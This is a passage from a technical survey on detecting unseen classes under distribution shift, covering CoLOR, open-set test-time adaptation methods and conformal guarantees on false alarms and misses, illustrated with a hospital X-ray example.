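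For example, suppose half of all pneumonia films show a pattern that appears in no other films. If 12% of the new hospital's films show it, then 24% of its films are pneumonia. If similar patterns imply that 60% of the films are clear and 6% are effusion, the known classes total 90%, so the other 10% must belong to a new class. Subtracting the distributions of the known classes, weighted by these proportions, from the deployment distribution leaves the distribution of the new class.

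Garg and colleagues' other condition is that the new class does not overlap with the known ones. Under either condition, their results require each known class to look the same as before, so they do not apply to a new scanner or to older patients, whose healthy chests look different.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

If the known classes can also change in appearance, the new class may be impossible to identify. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this by comparing two scenarios that produce the same data. An example with wildlife cameras illustrates the proof.

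Suppose an algorithm learns from labelled photographs of deer and foxes, and can recognise only four kinds of picture: a deer by day, a fox by day, a night picture and a fog picture. In training, 99% of the pictures of each animal are taken by day. The remaining 1% of deer pictures are taken in fog, and the remaining 1% of fox pictures are taken at night. The deployment batch is half night pictures and half fog pictures.

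| | Night pictures | Fog pictures |
|---|---|---|
| World A | Known animals | A new animal |
| World B | A new animal | Known animals |

The algorithm receives the same data in World A and World B, but every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. As in the impossibility results for domain adaptation, its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not help.

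Both worlds satisfy strong positivity, because the daytime pictures identify deer and foxes, and the new animal never appears in them. Each world also has a perfect detector, which flags fog pictures in World A and night pictures in World B. Chaudhari and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that every algorithm has an expected error of at least ½ on some problem with these properties. Wald and Saria had already proved a similar result without strong positivity.

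Real night pictures vary, and a person could probably recognise a badger in one. The example still applies to any model whose features capture the darkness but not the animal.

Two assumptions together make the new class identifiable again:

- The known classes stay within the support of the training data. Chaudhari and colleagues call any such change a *background shift*.
- The new class is *separable*, which means that it lies outside that support.

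The wildlife example satisfies the support assumption because the training data include a few night and fog pictures of known animals, but it violates separability because the new animal's pictures look just like some of the training pictures.

Under both assumptions, an input belongs to the new class exactly when the training distribution gives it zero probability. The deployment batch is still useful because a finite training set leaves many gaps between its examples, and most of these gaps are insignificant. The batch shows which ones fill up in deployment.

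These assumptions permit large changes. Dark films could go from 1% of the archive to half of the new hospital's films, and each disease could look different on average. But the assumptions rule out a scanner that swaps black and white, because its films lie outside the training support and would count as a new class. MNIST-M's coloured digits have the same problem. An unseen style and an unseen class can both appear as a new cluster of inputs, and comparing two samples cannot show which it is.

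### Flag many deployment inputs but few training inputs

A method that would work with unlimited data may still fail with a realistic amount. Wald and Saria propose a simple rule for this situation:

maximise the share of deployment inputs flagged

subject to the share of training inputs flagged being at most β

Here β is a small number such as 1%. Known deployment inputs resemble training inputs, so a detector that flags almost no training inputs should also flag few known deployment inputs. If it flags a large share of the batch, most of the flagged inputs probably belong to the new class.

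A plain discriminator, by contrast, minimises its total error in telling training data from deployment data, and a harmless change can contribute more to that total than a new class does. Suppose 10% of the training pictures were taken at night. In deployment, 60% of pictures show known animals at night, 30% known animals by day and 10% badgers, which look unlike anything in training. Suppose also that the model is too simple to flag both the night pictures and the badgers, but can flag either one.

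| What the model flags | Training pictures flagged | Deployment pictures flagged | Average error in telling the samples apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known animals at night | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Badgers | 0% | 10% | 45% |

Training a discriminator selects the model that flags night pictures, because that model has the lower error. When β is 1%, the constrained rule excludes that model and selects the one that flags badgers.

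A sufficiently flexible discriminator with unlimited data would rank badgers above night pictures. Night pictures are six times as common in deployment as in training, while badgers never occur in training, so their ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency is infinite. Wald and Saria do not expect flexible models to solve the problem in practice, because large networks often perform poorly on small groups and the new class is usually a small part of the batch.

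The constrained rule can also fail. Suppose one kind of familiar film made up 0.5% of the training archive and now makes up 40% of the new hospital's films. Flagging all of these films stays within a limit of 1% of training films and flags more of the batch than flagging tuberculosis would. Wald and Saria therefore make an assumption they call the scarcity of unicorns, which is that events that were rare in training do not become too common among the known deployment inputs.

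### How CoLOR works

Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the rule to large networks and to data with several known classes. Their method, CoLOR, works as follows:

1. The designers set aside part of the training data and part of the deployment batch for validation.
2. One network computes features for all inputs. A set of outputs uses them to predict the known classes, and ten more outputs each act as a separate novelty detector.
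3. Each novelty detector has a target, from 2% to 45%, for the share of the deployment batch to flag. Training pushes it to meet the target while flagging as few training inputs as possible.
4. On the validation data, the designers reject every detector that flags more than 1% of the training inputs. Among the rest, they keep the one that flags the most deployment inputs.

The ten targets are necessary because nobody knows how common the new class is. Training all ten detectors on shared features takes much less compute than training ten separate networks. The classification task also influences those features, and Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this makes them more robust to background shift.

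A theorem offered in support of the approach describes a case in which a discriminator does worse than guessing while a simplified version of CoLOR has an AUROC above 0.9. However, the theorem's printed conditions contradict each other, because they require the strength of the new class's signal to be at least 16/√n, where n is the number of deployment inputs, but together imply that it is below 2/√n.

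A simulation with 2,000 training samples, 3,000 dimensions and 15% new inputs at deployment gives better evidence. When the background shift and the new class lay in perpendicular directions, the discriminator had an AUROC of 0.51 and CoLOR had 0.94. That advantage depended on the new class being distinct from the shifted known class. CoLOR's AUROC fell to 0.69 when the angle between the two directions was 22.5 degrees, and to 0.29 at about 11 degrees.

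### The test on indoor and outdoor scenes

The clearest experiment used SUN397, a large collection of photographs of places. The known classes were broad categories of indoor scene, such as shopping and dining places. To create a background shift, Chaudhari and colleagues changed the mix of subtypes within each category, such as the proportions of bakeries and banquet halls. The new class was a group of natural outdoor scenes, such as forests and fields, and made up about 7% of the deployment batch. The researchers tested three such groups with five random splits each, using features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

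The table gives AUPRCs for detecting the new class. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.07.

| Method | How it works | Without background shift | With background shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Tells training and deployment inputs apart | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| uPU | Corrects a discriminator for the known inputs in the batch | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| PULSE | Garg and colleagues' method for label shift | 0.20 | 0.15 |
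| ANNA | Open-set adaptation designed for images | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| ARPL | Scores inputs by the classifier's largest logit, without using the batch | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CoLOR | Constrained rule | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Without a background shift, the new class was the only systematic difference between the samples, so the discriminator was essentially perfect, as expected from Blanchard and colleagues' argument. When the background also shifted, the discriminator had a second difference to learn, and its AUPRC fell by almost half. CoLOR's AUPRC fell by only 8 points and was the highest in 14 of the 15 runs.

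AUROC made the discriminator's problem look much milder, because it fell only from 1.00 to 0.91. CoLOR's fell from 1.00 to 0.98.

PULSE's low score is harder to interpret. PULSE did badly even without a background shift, when its assumption about the known classes held, so the shift cannot be the main reason it failed here.

The constrained rule accounts for most of CoLOR's advantage over the discriminator. A version trained only to detect novelty still had an AUPRC of 0.80. Training on both tasks also helped with classifying the known scenes. CoLOR's accuracy on them was 83%, compared with 72% for a classifier trained only on the labelled data. CAC, a method based on distances between features, was slightly more accurate at 85%, but its AUPRC for detecting the new class was only 0.18.

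These scores measure how well each method ranks the scenes, but choosing a threshold remains a problem. When water, ice and snow were the new class, the detectors CoLOR selected flagged 8% to 18% of the validation batch, although only about 6% of scenes were new. At least a quarter of the flags must therefore have been false in the best run, and about two thirds in the worst. The 1% limit applies to training inputs, and the false-alarm rate can be higher for known scenes whose subtypes have become more common.

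### Weaker results on small photographs and reviews

CoLOR's advantage was smaller on two other data sets. On CIFAR-100, the known classes were aquatic mammals, flowers, fish and birds, and the shift again changed the mix of subtypes. The new class, such as rockets or butterflies, made up about 7% of the batch. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for this test.

In the Amazon reviews data, the classes were product categories, and the shift changed the balance of positive and negative reviews. The new category made up 7% to 32% of the batch, with an average of 16%. One table in the paper swaps the shares for the two data sets, but the detailed results confirm these figures. The features came from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

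| Method | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUPRC | Amazon AUROC | Amazon AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| uPU | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ARPL | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| CoLOR | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

CoLOR had the best average on each detection measure, but sometimes only narrowly. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.01 higher than that of ARPL, which does not use the deployment batch. CoLOR had the highest AUPRC in 15 of 25 runs on CIFAR-100 and in 21 of 30 on Amazon reviews. On a combined measure of detecting the new class and classifying the known ones, it was slightly behind PULSE and ARPL on CIFAR-100 and level with ARPL on Amazon reviews.

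Background shift does not seem to be the main difficulty on CIFAR-100. Even without it, CoLOR and the discriminator both had an AUPRC of only 0.29 when new classes made up 5% of the batch. A network trained from scratch on a modest number of small photographs may not learn features that separate the new class well enough for either method.

The reviews partly violated the separability assumption. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of the new category, and even this classifier could not always separate it almost perfectly from the known ones. CoLOR still led on this data set, which is some evidence that it can work when the new and known categories overlap slightly.

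### When the new class is rare

The constrained rule helps most when the new class is uncommon. On the SUN397 scenes, CoLOR clearly outperformed the other methods when the new class made up less than 20% of the batch, but they quickly caught up once the share passed 30%.

In the wildlife example, if badgers made up 60% of the deployment pictures and known animals at night only 20%, flagging badgers would tell the training and deployment samples apart with an average error of 20%, compared with 45% for flagging night pictures. A plain discriminator would then select the right model without any constraint.

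The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 with photographs of babies as the new class. When babies made up about 7% of the batch, CoLOR had an AUPRC of 0.35 and the discriminator 0.25. In another test, where they made up about 23%, CoLOR had 0.80 and the discriminator 0.77. AUPRC tends to rise with the share of new inputs even when detection is no better, but CoLOR's relative advantage almost disappeared.

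At the other extreme, Chaudhari and colleagues report that all the baselines failed when the new class made up less than 1% of the batch. The new hospital's tuberculosis films, at 100 in 10,000, are at that limit. A new class this rare is easily lost among ordinary changes in the mix of patients. If a familiar kind of film grew from 1% of the archive to 3% of the new hospital's films, it would satisfy the constraint and outnumber the tuberculosis films three to one.

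To estimate how rare a class can be and still be detected, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest hiding one of the known classes, mixing it into a simulated deployment batch at different frequencies and seeing when the method stops finding it. The hospital could do this with its effusion films, although effusion may be easier to distinguish from pneumonia than tuberculosis is.

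## Can one model adapt and flag at the same time?

CoLOR needs a batch of deployment data before it can start. A hospital whose classifier keeps adapting would have to detect tuberculosis in the same stream of films that the classifier learns from. In this problem, called *open-set test-time adaptation*, the classifier must classify inputs from known classes, reject inputs from new ones, and keep updating itself without labels.

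The usual test mixes damaged images of known classes with damaged images of new classes. For example, the known classes might come from CIFAR-10-C, and the new ones from photographs of house numbers with the same noise, blur or fog added. The damage affects both groups equally, so it does not help to tell them apart.

### Why the two goals conflict

Adaptation methods such as Tent make predictions more confident, while many detectors rely on low confidence to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In the two-class case worked out earlier, the size of the entropy gradient is 0.05 for an input with 99% confidence and 0.22 for one with 80%, so the less confident prediction changes more. If the first input belongs to a known class and the second to a new one, adaptation narrows the difference in confidence that the detector uses to tell them apart.

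Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, found that Tent can make a network worse at both classifying known images and detecting new ones. On an even mixture of CIFAR-10-C photographs and house numbers, an unadapted network classified 81.7% of the photographs correctly and detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.779. Tent lowered these figures to 79.4% and 0.654.

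They blame both false confidence and the house numbers' distortion of the means and spreads that the normalisation layers recompute. But recomputing the normalisation without an entropy step improved both figures, to 84.2% and 0.804, so the entropy step seems to have caused most of the harm in this test.

Leaving the new-class inputs out of the update would help, but the system can only guess which ones they are.

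### Filter the new inputs, or make them less confident

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) propose OSTTA in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*. It updates the model only on inputs for which the current model is more confident than the original was. They observed that correctly labelled inputs dominate the updates, so wrong predictions tend not to gain confidence even when an adaptation method minimises their entropy. In Gao and colleagues' test, OSTTA reached an accuracy of 84.4%, but its AUROC of 0.727 was still below that of the unadapted network.

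Gao and colleagues' own method, UniEnt, also learns from the inputs it presumes to be new. It measures how closely each image's features, computed by the original network, match the classifier's weights for the nearest class. It then fits two bell curves to these scores and presumes that the images in the lower group are new. The update minimises

average H(presumed known) − a × average H(presumed new) − b × H(average prediction)

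H is entropy, and a and b are weights. The first term makes the network more confident about the images presumed to be known, and the second makes it less confident about the others. The third discourages the network from giving every image the same label. A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the hard split with each image's estimated probability of being known.

Tent with UniEnt added reached an accuracy of 84.3% and an AUROC of 0.923. Without the second term, which maximises entropy, accuracy was 85.0% and AUROC was 0.818, so the term greatly improved detection but slightly lowered accuracy. Outlier exposure also gives up some accuracy for better detection, but its training outliers are known in advance, whereas in UniEnt they have to be estimated.

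Putting an input in the wrong group can undo the benefit of adaptation. In the earlier example, ten entropy-minimising steps raised the film's predicted probability of pneumonia from 60% to 90%. Ten entropy-maximising steps would instead lower it to 51%, so the prediction for a pneumonia film in the wrong group would be close to chance.

### How often the guess is wrong

In April 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how well several scores sort known images from new ones. Even with the best possible entropy threshold, which nobody could find without the true answers, the share sorted correctly was 76% on CIFAR-10-C, 70% on CIFAR-100-C, 60% on TinyImageNet-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. Random sorting of an even mixture would get 50%. (The ImageNet-C figure may be imprecise. All five sorting results for that data set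 are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a sample of only 240 images.)

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested the methods' own filters on CIFAR-10-C and house numbers. UniEnt's filter rejected 77% of the house numbers and OSTTA's rejected 53%.

They also found that the usual accuracy figures don't account for known images that the model wrongly rejects. UniEnt labelled 84.7% of known images correctly when it accepted everything. With a threshold chosen to balance the two goals, it rejected 90% of the house numbers but accepted and correctly labelled only 65% of the known images.

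### ROSETTA separates direction from length

Zhao and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the length of the feature vectors. Ignoring a constant, the logit for class c is

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖a‖ cos θ_c

Here a is the image's feature vector, w_c is the classifier's weight vector for class c, and θ_c is the angle between them. Because w_c stays fixed during adaptation, the network can become more confident by turning a towards w_c or by increasing the length of a.

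Lengthening works for any input, whether or not its label is right. If a factor s multiplies every logit, the entropy changes at the rate

dH/ds = −s Var(z)

The variance weights each class by its predicted probability. It is never negative, so longer features reduce the entropy unless all the logits are equal.

Tent adjusts parameters that all inputs share, so minimising the entropy of known images can lengthen the features of unfamiliar ones too. Zhao and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10-C, where feature lengths grew during adaptation but stayed stable without it. This is a problem because classifiers usually give unfamiliar inputs shorter features, a difference that detectors can use. Zhao and colleagues' detector uses the *energy score*, −log Σ exp(z_c), which is higher when the logits z_c are small.

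Their method, ROSETTA, still minimises entropy on the presumed known images, but it replaces entropy maximisation with two other losses:

- The *angular loss* is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a presumed known image's features and the running average for its predicted class. Making the features longer does not reduce this loss.
- The *feature-norm loss* is the sum of the absolute values of a presumed new image's features. Reducing it shrinks the features, and with them the logits.

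One loss therefore acts on direction and the other on length. They are not fully separate, because the entropy term still pushes features to be longer and both losses depend on the same imperfect sorting.

Adding the angular loss to entropy minimisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.0% to 85.7% and AUROC from 0.818 to 0.856. Adding the feature-norm loss then raised AUROC to 0.938 but lowered accuracy to 84.3%. ROSETTA thus reduces the trade-off between accuracy and detection but does not remove it.

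The table gives Zhao and colleagues' main results. UniEnt and ROSETTA are both added to Tent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 | 28.2% | 0.496 |
| Recomputed normalisation | 84.2% | 0.804 | 57.2% | 0.725 | 43.6% | 0.559 |
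| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 | 45.8% | 0.513 |
| OSTTA | 84.4% | 0.727 | 60.0% | 0.754 | 47.9% | 0.529 |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.923 | 59.1% | 0.893 | 47.5% | 0.563 |
| ROSETTA | 84.3% | 0.938 | 59.4% | 0.915 | 48.0% | 0.574 |

ROSETTA improves modestly on UniEnt, and the result depends on the method it is added to. When Zhao and colleagues added both to OSTTA, ROSETTA had higher accuracy than UniEnt+ on the two CIFAR tests but a lower AUROC.

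On ImageNet-C, every method in the table detects new classes only slightly better than guessing, if at all. The images of new classes come from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently mislabels them. Since the classifier here is also a ResNet-50, this is an unusually hard test.

### What the methods of late 2026 add

Two papers from November 2026 address different weaknesses. Hu and colleagues try to improve how known images are sorted from new ones. Their method, UAPA, combines a similarity score like UniEnt's with an uncertainty score based on the size of the logits. It still minimises entropy on the images presumed known and maximises it on those presumed new. It also pulls the features of presumed known images towards their class average and pushes those of presumed new images away from all the class averages.

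UAPA reached an accuracy of 84.5% and an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR-10-C, and 60.1% and 0.933 on CIFAR-100-C. In the same comparison, ROSETTA's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 0.851, below UniEnt's 0.922 and below the 0.938 that Zhao and colleagues reported for ROSETTA. Hu and colleagues used batches of 100 images instead of 200, which might explain some of the difference between the two ROSETTA results. The ranking of ROSETTA and UniEnt is therefore uncertain.

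In Bian and colleagues' tests, the system gave the wrong label to 25% of the images it had correctly sorted as known.

The ClassReST method trains a small network before deployment on labelled pairs of clean and damaged images. The network learns to correct the damaged image's features so that the correct class outscores the other classes by about the same margin as on the clean image. It then stays frozen while the rest of the system adapts. On streams with a changing mixture of four kinds of damage, the full system reached an accuracy of 61.0% and an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 54.1% and 0.730 for DOCO, the adaptation method it builds on. Training the network requires labelled images and some idea of what the damage will look like.

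A month earlier, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, had proposed TALOR, a method that corrects the features without updating the model. A classifier's final layer amplifies some directions in the features and nearly ignores others. TALOR estimates how the ignored directions predict the amplified ones, then subtracts the predicted part and the average. It assumes the ignored directions reflect the damage more than the class.

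Adding TALOR to an unadapted vision transformer raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 55.9% and its average AUROC over six collections of new classes from 0.680 to 0.835. UniEnt had a slightly higher accuracy, 56.7%, but a lower average AUROC, 0.767.

Results from all three papers suggest that better sorting alone would not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave TALOR the true groups, its AUROC rose to 0.863 but its accuracy did not improve. When Hu and colleagues replaced UAPA's sorting with UniEnt's, average accuracy over the two CIFAR tests fell by only 0.5 points and AUROC by 0.7. Bian and colleagues' mislabelled images were already in the right group. In each case, much of the improvement came from better features. Perfect sorting might still help UniEnt more, because its updates push the two groups in opposite directions.

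### Synthetic damage and easy new classes

Most of this evidence comes from artificially damaged photographs, and tests with other changes are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues took a model that labels each pixel in street scenes and adapted it to real fog, night, rain and snow. ROSETTA improved on Tent by at most 0.25 points on the standard measure of overlap with the true regions. This test did not measure detection. On videos of actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, adding ROSETTA's losses to an existing method raised average accuracy by about 1 point and AUROC by 3.

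Li and Shelhamer used the artistic renderings of ImageNet-R as examples of known classes and ordinary ImageNet-O photographs as examples of new ones. UniEnt's AUROC was 0.39, worse than guessing, probably because the known classes appeared in an unfamiliar style and the new classes in a familiar one. A detector sensitive to style would therefore tend to rank the known classes as less familiar than the new ones. SoTTA, which updates only on confident predictions, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the same test, although its accuracy on ImageNet-C had fallen to 4%.

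House numbers are also easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles. Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in which the known and new classes came from the same CIFAR collection. UAPA's AUROC was 0.643, the best of the methods compared, but recomputing the normalisation alone gave 0.621. This test is probably closer to the hospital's problem, because tuberculosis resembles pneumonia more than house numbers resemble animals or vehicles.

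### Half the inputs are new in most tests

The main tests in all these papers use equal numbers of known and new images, which Yang and colleagues call the common protocol. At the new hospital, only 1% of films show tuberculosis. Suppose a system correctly sorts 76% of familiar films and 76% of new ones, which is about the best result on CIFAR-10-C. Out of 10,000 films, it would treat 2,452 as new, and only 76 of those would show tuberculosis. An update that made the classifier less confident about those 2,452 films would act almost entirely on familiar ones.

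Some papers vary the share of new inputs, but not down to 1%. Hu and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10-C and found that UAPA scored highest at every share on a combined measure of classification and detection. Li and Shelhamer found that raising the share from 25% to 75% on ImageNet-C lowered OSTTA's accuracy from 40% to 35% and UniEnt's from 37% to 32%. It did little further harm when new inputs arrived in separate batches, as in an outbreak.

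Rare new classes should distort plain adaptation less, so guarding against them helps less, but wrongly sorting familiar inputs still does harm. Zhao and colleagues measured that harm on streams with no new classes. UniEnt's accuracy was 2.6 points below Tent's on CIFAR-10-C and 1.5 points below on ImageNet-C. ROSETTA's was 1.8 points below Tent's on CIFAR-10-C and 1.1 points above on ImageNet-C. UniEnt fits two groups to every batch, so it can label familiar images as new even when the batch contains no new classes.

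## What can be guaranteed about false alarms, misses and errors?

A hospital might want a guarantee that the detector will flag few familiar films, that it will miss few unfamiliar ones, or that the classifier will mislabel few of the films it accepts. Some theorems provide these guarantees, but each guarantee requires different data. The first requires only familiar films, while the second requires a sample that already contains unfamiliar ones. The third requires unlabelled deployment films and an assumption about the labelling rule. Benchmark results don't provide any of these guarantees, since a high AUROC on images of house numbers is weak evidence about performance on tuberculosis films.

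### Few false alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out scores gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% on similar films. *Conformal inference*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns this into an exact statement. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to novelty detection. The designers train any detector on some of the familiar films, then score n others that they held back. A new film x gets the p-value

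p(x) = (1 + number of held-out films with S(xᵢ) ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 held-out films score at least as high as the new one, p = 3/100. (Bates and colleagues use scores that are lower for unfamiliar inputs, so their inequality points the other way.)

If the new film is familiar, it and the 99 held-out films are 100 draws from the same source, so it is equally likely to have any rank and has a 3% chance of being among the top three. Flagging every film with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the score measures. Even a detector with random scores meets this limit, but it catches only 5% of the tuberculosis films.

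The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets a hospital might draw, but each hospital has only one. The real false-alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of held-out films and ℓ is (n + 1) times the chosen level, rounded down. At a level of 5%, about 9% of hospitals with 99 held-out films would have a real rate above 8%, and about 8% of hospitals with 999 films would have a real rate above 6%.

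Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that raises the p-values to allow for an unlucky draw of held-out films. With 1,000 films, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. At least 90% of hospitals then get a valid false-alarm rate at every threshold at once.

Radiologists may care more about the share of flags that are false, which depends on how rare tuberculosis is. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this share at or below a chosen level q on average, counting it as zero when there are no flags. It sorts the p-values of m new films, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the k films with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out films.

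This is demanding when unfamiliar films are rare. With 10,000 films and q = 10%, flagging 100 of them requires p-values of 0.001 or less. With n held-out films, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the hospital needs at least 999 of them. It also needs a detector that ranks tuberculosis films above 99.9% of familiar ones. With a weaker detector, the procedure meets its guarantee by flagging few films or none.

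### When the familiar films change

The ranking argument fails if familiar films at the new hospital come from a different source than the held-out films. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the new scanner raises them all by 0.8. A threshold that used to flag 5% of familiar films would then flag 20%.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair conformal methods with importance weights, the ratios w(x) that domain adaptation uses to refit a classifier. Applied to detection, each held-out film counts in proportion to its weight:

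p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of held-out films with S(xᵢ) ≥ S(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all held-out films)

In the earlier example, each dark film has a weight of 4 and every other film a weight of about 0.67. Suppose 10 of the 99 held-out films are dark, and only two films, both dark, score higher than a new dark film. The unweighted p-value is 0.03, so a 5% threshold flags the new film. Weighting raises the p-value to (4 + 4 + 4) / (4 + 40 + 59.3), or about 0.12, so the film is no longer flagged.

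Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 noise measurements of aerofoils to test the weights on prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The intervals contained the answer 90.2% of the time when the mix of inputs stayed the same, and 82.2% when it changed. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated by a classifier. The data had only five input variables, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate than for X-rays. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same kind of weighting for label shift.

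In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) extend the idea to detecting outliers. They assume the familiar deployment inputs differ from the held-out ones by a known ratio, while the unfamiliar inputs can be anything. Weighting can break the pattern of dependence between p-values that the usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg needs, so they designed a new procedure that keeps the average share of flags that are false below q. The two procedures hardly differed in practice. On records of a bank's marketing calls, they disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 cases.

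The bank test also shows that a false-alarm guarantee implies little about misses. The test treated successful calls, about a tenth of the total, as outliers. A one-class SVM trained without successful calls found far fewer of them than a classifier trained on both kinds of call, although the share of false alarms among flagged calls stayed under control with both methods. *ConfHit* (2026) builds on such p-values to give guarantees about designs from generative models.

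A hospital would struggle to obtain the ratio. Jin and Candès knew it because they created the changes in their tests, but the hospital would have to estimate it from the new films, which include tuberculosis. Where tuberculosis films are common and training films are rare, the estimated ratio is very large. Because w(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, a large weight raises p. If a tuberculosis film gets a weight of 100 and the 99 held-out films weigh 99 in total, p is at least 100/199, or about 0.50, and the detector never flags the film. The weights need to describe the change in familiar films alone, but the hospital cannot yet tell which films are familiar.

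It may be simpler to compute the p-values from unlabelled films taken at the new hospital. If 1% of these films show tuberculosis and all of those score near the top, flagging the top 5% flags only about 4% of the familiar films, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. However, a new threshold cannot help if the scanner has made the ranking unreliable.

### False alarms within groups

A detector can have a 5% false-alarm rate overall and a much higher one for some kinds of input. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, study systems that draw a box around each object in a picture and name the object. Familiar objects get different novelty scores depending on the box's size and whether the edge of the picture cuts it off. Lee and colleagues therefore compute each p-value using only familiar boxes of similar size and with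 the same contact with the edge.

They tested this on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K), and took unfamiliar objects from two other collections. The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across groups at a nominal level of 5%, and the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects.

| Familiar boxes used for comparison | Photographs: false alarms | Photographs: misses | Driving: false alarms | Driving: misses |
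|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 80.2% | 0–36.6% | 38.8% |
| Similar size | 2.5–6.3% | 40.7% | 3.4–36.2% | 19.3% |
| Similar size, same edge contact | 0.8–7.4% | 41.1% | 2.6–5.3% | 22.0% |
| Same, with a correction for size within each group | 0.8–7.5% | 36.7% | 2.6–5.8% | 19.1% |

Grouping also halved the misses, because a single threshold was too strict for some boxes and too lenient for others. But the detector still missed more than a third of the unfamiliar objects in photographs, and no theorem limits its miss rate.

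Some groups slightly exceed 5%. The theorem requires the comparison boxes to be interchangeable with new familiar ones, but Lee and colleagues took theirs from the pictures used to train the system. Boxes within a picture also depend on one another.

A hospital could do the same for children and adults if it holds back enough films from each group, but it has no comparison films for a scanner it has never used.

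### Few misses

Limiting misses requires some information about the unfamiliar films. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get it from an unlabelled sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designers also need a clean sample of familiar inputs and the share α of the mixed sample that is unfamiliar. If F(λ) is the share of a sample that scores below the threshold λ, then

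miss rate = [F_mixed(λ) − (1 − α) F_clean(λ)] / α

Suppose 10% of the mixed films show tuberculosis, and 80% of the clean films and 72.5% of the mixed films score below some threshold. Familiar films account for 0.9 × 80 = 72 of the 72.5 percentage points, which leaves 0.5 for tuberculosis films. Since tuberculosis films make up 10% of the sample, the detector misses 5% of them. The method chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q, which keeps false alarms as low as possible.

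Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the 72.5% were wrong by one point, the miss rate would be wrong by ten. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real miss rate is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that is about 7,900 inputs when half the mixed sample is unfamiliar, 315,000 when a tenth is, and 35 million when one in a hundred is.

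The theorem's guarantee is very conservative. In a simulation where 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and the target was to catch 98% of those, the method caught 93% on average with 10,000 inputs per sample. The theorem would have required 6.4 million inputs to guarantee the catch rate that 95 of 100 runs achieved. The method fell much further short of the target with smaller samples, catching 71% with 100 inputs per sample.

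Designers who do not know the exact value of α can use an upper limit instead, as long as unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a survey of freshwater insects, where scientists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to new species. But in tests on six data sets, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

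The guarantee covers only future unfamiliar inputs from the same source as those in the mixed sample, so it does not extend to the next new disease. It also requires familiar films to have the same distribution in both samples. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve centred at 0 in the clean sample, but the scanner shifts the centre to 0.8 in the mixed sample, where a tenth of the films show tuberculosis and have scores centred at 3. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold chosen for a 5% miss rate would miss about 34% of the tuberculosis films, because the method counts some high-scoring familiar films as detected tuberculosis.

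### Few errors among the films that the classifier accepts

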